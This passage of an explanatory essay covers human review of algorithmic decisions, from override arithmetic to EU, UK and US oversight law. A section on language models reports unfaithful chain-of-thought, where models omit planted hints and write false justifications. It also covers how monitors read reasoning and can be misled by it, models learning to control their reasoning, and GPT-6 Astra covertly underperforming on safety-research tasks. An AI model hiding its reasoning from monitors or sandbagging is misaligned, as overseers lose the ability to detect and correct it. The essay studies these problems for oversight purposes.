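Even rejecting predictions by confidence can greatly change the reviewer's task. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and its confidence separates the cases into two groups.

| Group | Cases | Model right | Model wrong | Ratio of override rates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 780 | 20 | 39 |
| Doubtful | 200 | 120 | 80 | 1.5 |
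| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 9 |

Reviewing only the doubtful cases therefore lowers the break-even ratio from 9 to 1.5.

Take a reviewer who overrides 50% of wrong predictions and 20% of right ones, a ratio of 2.5. The number of right decisions would be:

- with no review, 900
- with review of every case, 900 + 50 − 180 = 770
- with review of the doubtful cases only, 900 + 40 − 24 = 916.

The same reviewer therefore makes the results worse under one arrangement and better under the other. A reviewer who checks only a fifth of the cases also has five times as long for each.

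The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges both groups equally well, but the doubtful cases may be hard for people too. If the reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong predictions and 30% of the right ones among the doubtful cases, the total is 900 + 32 − 36 = 896, and the review no longer helps. An institution has to measure both override rates on the doubtful cases themselves.

The 20 confident errors never reach a person, so even a perfect reviewer could raise the total only to 980. These may be the most damaging errors, for example if the model has learned a misleading clue and applies it confidently. An overconfident model would leave more errors unreviewed. If half the doubtful cases received high scores, with the same error rate as the rest, 60 errors would miss review instead of 20.

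Regular checks on a random sample can show whether the cases the model is confident about are still safe to leave unreviewed. In the example, 100 of these cases would contain an average of 2.5 errors. If the model's accuracy on them fell to 90%, the average would rise to 10. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a failing system, because they can track results across many patients. Neely adds that organisations should set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

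### Explaining the doubtful cases

Explanations that mainly make people accept more advice help less when only doubtful cases are routed to a reviewer. In the used-car experiment, explanations reduced overrides of right advice by 4.7 percentage points and overrides of wrong advice by 2.3. If they had the same effect here, someone reviewing all 1,000 cases would keep about 42 right answers they would otherwise have overridden and miss about two corrections they would otherwise have made, a net gain of 40 right answers. For someone reviewing only the 200 doubtful cases, the net gain would be about four.

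Explanations that help people find errors keep most of their value when the reviewer sees only the doubtful cases, because 80 of the 100 errors are in that group. If the reviewer corrected ten percentage points more of the wrong predictions they saw, and nothing else changed, they would make ten more right decisions when reviewing every case and eight more when reviewing only the doubtful ones.

Miller's approach also suits the doubtful cases, because there are fewer of them, the reviewer has more time for each, and the model has no clearly best answer to recommend. Spillner and colleagues suggest trying two-step review only when the AI's confidence is low. Both ideas are plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested either one on cases that a model had deferred.

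An explanation could also include the reason a case needs human review. If the forest's prediction about a loan is uncertain because income and debt support opposite decisions, the officer can check both figures in the file. If it is uncertain because the training data included few applicants like this one, scores for income and debt are a poor guide, and the officer would do better to ask the applicant for more information.

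## Does this kind of review work for language models and AI agents?

The loan officer, the radiologist and the fraud analyst each review one prediction at a time, either a label or a score. A large language model generates text, so it might instead give the bank a ten-page credit report. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that long texts often have no single correct answer to check against, and that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can review them.

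A language model can also write its own explanation of its answer, whereas LIME and SHAP test a model from outside. People may also have to make many more decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its coding agent asks developers for permission so often that they face "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions every day.

### Reasoning before the answer and after it

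Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A justification that the model writes after the answer cannot have affected it, just as the rationales that GPT-4V wrote for another model's diagnoses could not have affected those diagnoses.

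Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess a loan application. If the model works out the ratio of debt to income and then recommends refusal, a different ratio might have led to a different recommendation. If it mentions the ratio only after recommending refusal, the written ratio played no part in the recommendation.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may have little influence on that answer, because the model may have already computed the answer internally. Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the final answer changed. The answer changed much more often on some tasks than on others.

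Many reviewers never see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI gives its customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and that some Anthropic models leave it out by default.

### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning mentions something they know swayed its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". This pushed the models towards "A" on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern and often gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

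Those models wrote out steps because the researchers asked them to. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on two reasoning models, which learn in training to write a chain of thought. They added hints to test questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer:

mention rate = cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

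The average rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

A low mention rate does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper in which Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. But the omission matters to a reviewer even if every written step is sound. If a loan file contains a note that the branch manager would prefer a refusal, the officer needs to know whether the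 note affected the recommendation.

To find out without relying on the stated reasoning, the officer can delete the note and run the model again. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so the officer would need to compare several runs with the note and several without it.

### Written reasoning as evidence for a monitor

Developers also have other models read the reasoning and flag signs of trouble, since no person could read all of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that cheats is more monitorable if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to.

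*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes how researchers measure this. A monitor receives the reasoning and some context, but not the model's final answer, and must predict something about that answer, such as whether a planted hint influenced it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. But a test by the UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite result. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations in a simulation when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the drop in detection. The reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable, as persuasive rationales did for some human reviewers. The institute also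 warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) asked whether written reasoning will remain useful. The study, by Wang and colleagues, examined four influences: initial training on text (pretraining), the model's architecture, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) and training on text that other models wrote. It did not measure monitorability itself but two stand-ins for it:

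- how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning
- how well a model can control what its reasoning contains when instructed to.

A model that does well on the first can leave more of its work unwritten. The study found that this ability improves with some changes of architecture and as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word i | earlier words) )

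Here N is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. If that probability is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Developers try to lower perplexity because this makes models more capable in general, but the same improvement makes them harder to monitor.

For the second measure, a tester might ask a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, which OpenAI considered reassuring. By October, the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* was reporting that the success rate had risen from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

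The earlier of the two OpenAI studies found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly reduced this kind of control, while the November study found that reinforcement learning and model-written data can increase it. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, but calls both measures imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* gives a reason for caution, because the relationship between control and monitorability across 12 models changed with the instruction and the test.

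A model's reasoning may also not show a reviewer why its work was poor. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research. The model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on those and about 16% on the others. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz's discussion of OpenAI's report, quotes its finding that when researchers first noticed the problem, the reasoning in most sessions contained no obvious decision to do worse. One OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic.

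### What readers go by

Even faithful reasoning helps only if readers can tell good reasoning from bad. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, which covers two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. The team then gave a final answer.

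| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is complementary performance by a wide margin. The conditions were favourable, because the question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AI have different strengths, and because a trivia answer is often easier to recognise than to recall. Teams also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% across the rounds.

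Sometimes a player could check an explanation in seconds. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI described the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The team had already given that answer and kept it.

Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of each explanation, from its length to the quality of its reasoning. For one feature at a time, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns the feature into a probability:

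P(answer is right) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(a + b × feature) ) )

The numbers a and b are those that best fit the data. A second set of regressions predicts whether the team would choose the answer.

| Feature of the explanation | What it predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | Whether the answer was right | 76% |
| Coherent reasoning | Whether the answer was right | 72% |
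| Quotations | Whether people chose it | 70% |
| Similarity in meaning | Whether people chose it | 66% |
| Shared words | Whether people chose it | 63% |

Whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question was the only feature to rank among the six best predictors of both. In one round, a player said "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to that AI's answer, which was right.

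The gap between the two lists suggests that people judge explanations by their surface features, but the evidence is indirect. A language model rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and it may have rated them higher when it identified the right answer. The regressions also do not show that quotations caused people to choose an answer. An experienced player coded the reasons that teams gave in recorded discussions, and attributed only 4.4% of decisions to explanations, compared with 54.8% to agreement between the AIs and 35.0% to the players' own knowledge.

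An AI's agreement could mislead teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall.

### Turning internal activity into text

If written reasoning leaves things out, a reviewer could also examine the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers called activations. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers have trained other models to describe them in words.

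Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, V, turns an activation h into a description. The other, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the difference between the original and the reconstruction, which in simplified form is

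error = ‖ h − R( V(h) ) ‖²

Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers cannot compare the description with the truth. They can instead rebuild the activation and measure the error. For an activation of (3, 4) and a reconstruction of (3, 3), the error is 0² + 1² = 1.

A small error shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that a person will read it correctly. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and the two copies could in principle come to use words with meanings that a reader wouldn't know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether descriptions revealed facts that a reader could infer from the conversation, such as a user's occupation, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to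 work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those using the comparison methods.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so in its output. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods, which is more convincing than a plausible description alone.

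*LatentQA* instead trains a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers about them, so that a person can ask the decoder about a new activation. This allows more specific questions, but someone has to produce the training pairs, and their labels are only approximate.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus towards research that could soon help with safety, partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

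All these tools require access to a model's activations, so a bank that rents a language model could not run them itself.

### Approving an agent's actions

An agent such as Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

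Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. They may do so for reasons of taste as well as safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off.

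To measure how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its automated check, a model that decides whether each action is safe enough to proceed.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Share |
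|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

The testers caught only six commands that the automated check had missed, so requiring both would have added less than one percentage point. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start.

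Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. The testers were not protecting their own work, and a developer whose own files were at risk might be more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, while a reviewer's value under the break-even condition also depends on how many safe commands they block.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

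The automated check amounts to deferral. It lets safe actions proceed, blocks risky ones and returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue is only part of the problem. They draw on a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A developer who only approves an agent's code gradually becomes less familiar with it and then relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes.

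They add that if developers treat these approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people accept. Reviewers would then have even less to examine, and their approvals would be an even worse guide to quality.

Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence for some steps than for others. The testers' results fit a decline in attention over one session, but they don't measure skills lost over months or years. For evidence of that loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, studies of AI assistance and users' own reports. They present the feedback loop as a possibility, not a measured effect.

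Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that using an explanation takes attention and expertise, which long use of AI may weaken.

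Their proposals therefore cover working conditions as well as software. Software could group related actions into one review, which fits the finding that people scrutinise plans more than single commands. Employers could schedule breaks, have reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that reviewers do not benefit from approving the AI's work. Employers could also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance. They also propose asking reviewers to record their own view first, but experiments on that practice have had mixed results.

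### Outputs that are easy to check

Some language model output is much easier to verify than a forecast about a borrower. When Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the proof was in Lean, so a computer could check every step. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody has to read the proof or know how the model found it to accept the result, but people still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

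This is the clearest case for Fok and Weld's argument about verification. Software tests offer a weaker form of this protection. They can run after every change without tiring anyone, but they cover only situations someone thought to test. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests.

Cited evidence relies more on the reader to check it. A quotation lets a reviewer compare a claim with its source, but Mitchell and colleagues also cite a finding that people take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. If an agent's credit report states an applicant's income and links to the payslip, the loan officer can open the link and confirm the figure in seconds. The officer would have to search the file to find out whether the agent overlooked a second loan, because the report has no citation for something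 it leaves out.

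## What does the law ask of the reviewer and the explanation, and who bears the blame?

Suppose a loan officer accepts a mistaken prediction, and the bank refuses someone who would have repaid. The applicant may want an explanation, a new decision or compensation. Their rights depend partly on what the officer did, because several laws treat a decision differently if a person reviewed it. Genuine review can exempt a system from stricter requirements under data protection law in the EU and the UK, and under American rules on medical software. The EU's AI Act instead requires review.

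### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

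The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an officer sign every result. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's ability to repay (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a low score. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also wanted applicants to have someone who could explain the score, since the lender usually does not know how the agency calculated it.

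The ruling sets no limit on how often a lender may follow a score, and any limit would be hard to reconcile with the evidence on accuracy. If a score is right 95% of the time, even a perfect officer would follow it in 95% of cases. An ordinary officer would probably do best to follow it every time, since overrides improve accuracy only if the officer is more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong score as a right one. A high rate of agreement is therefore consistent with both careful checking and no checking.

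In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a company must tell a person about an automated decision, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, which the Court interpreted as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

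The Court's suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. Feature attribution can fail to provide the same information, as it did in the invented loan model, where income had a Shapley value of zero. The words "actually applied" also imply that the explanation must be faithful, which would rule out a rationale from a language model that saw only the application and the result.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize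 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A bank can now make most such decisions without a special justification, unless they involve sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

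The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and it lets a minister declare by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, in March 2026. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, as Freeths noted in *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

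According to a legal summary from Chambers, the expected standard is that a person must take an active and genuine part, be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority to change it. Cigna's doctors had the authority to reject a refusal, but their one-second reviews would hardly count as taking an active part. Organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment of May 2026.

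The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Its rules on automation do not apply to a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An unused opportunity would be enough, so a reviewer who signed refusals in batches would meet the test.

Neither test requires a post-hoc explanation. A chart of feature scores might help an officer take an active part, but showing the chart would not prove that the officer had done so. A bank would have better evidence if it recorded what the officer checked and why the officer agreed.

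### Medical software in the United States

American law regulates much medical software as a device, so the manufacturer may need permission before selling it. Software that advises health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance that explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria. The FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier.

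Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so no explanation can exempt it. The systems described earlier for chest X-rays, thyroid scans and photographs of moles remain devices, with or without a heat map. Software that gives its recommendations to patients also remains a device. The fourth criterion matters mainly for software that works from symptoms, test results and medical records.

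For that software, the FDA recommends giving the professional:

- the intended users and patients
- the information that the software needs, and its required quality
- a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the results of testing, including any groups of patients for whom it may do worse
- relevant facts about this patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

A list of SHAP scores would supply little of this. It might help a doctor see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which the FDA also considers useful, but it would not show whether anyone had tested the software on similar patients. One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure by matching the patient's records to published guidelines. The software names the guidelines and reports any missing information. A doctor can compare the match with the guideline, so this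 explanation helps verify the recommendation as well as describe how the software produced it.

The FDA does not accept that software for critical, urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An earlier version of the guidance dealt with urgency mostly under the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. The change ties urgency more directly to the reviewer's ability to check. The agency also gives automation bias as a reason for its approach, and notes that the bias grows under time pressure.

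The test still assumes that professionals with enough time, training and information will rely on their own judgement. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Radiologists who could read GPT-4's reasoning still accepted many of its wrong diagnoses. The exemption depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to enable, and the FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. A company can therefore qualify without measuring how many errors doctors catch.

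### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, including those for hiring and credit assessment. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also supply it in a way that enables the reviewer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

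- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Adding a loan officer to the decision would therefore not seem to take a credit model out of the high-risk class or free the reviewer from these duties.

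A bank can give reviewers the power to override by adding a button and setting a clear policy, but the other abilities are harder to provide. In the heart-sound trial, few participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. Awareness of bias may also have little effect by itself, since a warning did not stop participants in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment from following discriminatory advice.

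Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, so it does not require feature attribution. A SHAP chart would count as such a tool, but the reviewer also has to interpret it correctly, which is hard if the bank does not explain the background cases. The chart would not show the model's general limits or a gradual decline in its accuracy.

The article sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch, but it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which gives a regulator grounds to ask for evidence. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Two qualified people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The rule does not require an explanation of how the system reached the identification.

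An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed companies' deadline for meeting these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new deadline is 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make certain systems comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

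### A right to an explanation of the decision

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86* of the same Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right can apply even where an officer genuinely reviewed the case.

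Feature scores could supply only part of such an explanation, because they describe the prediction and the applicant is entitled to an explanation of the decision. Suppose the forest recommends refusal because of high debt, but the officer refuses because a payslip looks false. A chart showing debt as the main factor would describe the forest's prediction accurately but mislead the applicant about the reason for the refusal. The bank must also state what the officer considered and how much weight the officer gave to the forest's recommendation.

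The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient could not use it to question a diagnosis from such a system. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this condition may make the right secondary to the GDPR.

Article 86's starting date is less clear than Article 14's. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the amended timetable, which postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system for an applicant to ask about.

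### Green's case against oversight requirements

All these rules rely on the reviewer to some extent, and the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that this is a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the survey that Dedyaev cited, he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful.

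Green objects that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as noticing wrong predictions and correcting bias. Green also argues that the requirement does harm even when it fails to improve decisions, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. An agency can justify using a score that would otherwise be too unreliable by promising that an official will make the final decision. If the score then causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

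IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. Exemptions make this worse by rewarding the appearance of review. A manufacturer that can describe its software as reviewable may avoid the FDA's device rules, which could otherwise require more evidence that the software works.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm.

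The evidence on officials' overrides supports Green's first objection in some places but not others. Most bail judges' overrides made decisions worse, but child protection workers seem to have improved on the scores they saw. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency with good evidence could keep its reviewers. It is less clear what should happen when the evidence is poor. If an agency rejects the algorithm, its officials may do worse without it than the algorithm would have, so the agency should have to test its existing procedure in the same way. The proposal suits public bodies better than banks, which do not normally put their lending methods to a public vote, though a financial regulator could still demand the same evidence.

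### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when it fails. She named this effect after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The difference, she argues, is that blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers.

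One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew's response made the plane stall. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them at the hardest moment.

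The legal consequences were clearer after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and bore some blame, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a machine for hours in case it failed, which people do badly.

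A loan officer or doctor with the power to override is in a comparable position, and an explanation could increase their share of the blame. Suppose a heat map highlights bone density, as in the experiment with biased models, and the doctor misses its significance and accepts a wrong diagnosis. An investigator could later say that the warning was on the screen. The heat map would be a record of what the doctor might have noticed, even though it hadn't made the doctor likely to notice it.

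Reviewers can also shift blame away from themselves, as Albright's account of the Kentucky bail decisions suggests. A reviewer may follow the model to avoid blame, while the institution keeps the reviewer for the same reason, so each can blame the other after a mistake.

### Responsibility without better accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept much of this evidence and still want a named person to make the decision. However accurate a model is on average, a refused applicant needs someone who can listen, give reasons and change the result. Crootof and colleagues list justification, dignity and accountability among the roles of a person in an automated process, and none of these depends on how many of the model's errors the person catches. A manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or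 go to court.

Letting applicants contest decisions can also improve accuracy, because an applicant who objects may bring information that the model lacked, such as the parental leave in the earlier mortgage case. Suppose a model refuses 200 applicants, 170 of them rightly and 30 wrongly. To reduce errors, an officer who reviews every refusal must override wrong refusals at more than 5.7 times the rate of correct ones. If half of the wrongly refused applicants and a tenth of the rightly refused ones appeal, the officer reviews 15 wrong refusals and 17 correct ones, and the required ratio falls to about 1.1.

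An appeals process reviews only the decisions that people contest. In the example, 15 wrongly refused applicants do not appeal, so the officer never sees their cases. People with little time, money or confidence may be the least likely to object. A right to contest therefore cannot replace testing the model or checking a random sample of its refusals.

The argument from responsibility is convincing only if the named person has real control. An officer can fairly answer for a refusal if they can open the file, contact the applicant and overturn the decision without penalty. Naming someone who must clear hundreds of cases an hour is unfair and creates the crumple zone that Elish describes. The executive who chose the model, set its threshold and decided how long each review may last has more control over the errors, and should answer for those choices.

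Giving a person responsibility for a decision can also make it less accurate. The bail judges were identifiable and accountable, and their overrides still increased misconduct. A legislature might accept some loss of accuracy so that a person, rather than a score, decides whether someone goes to jail. The same loss is harder to justify for routine loans, where the bank could let the model decide and give every refused applicant quick access to an officer who can change the result.
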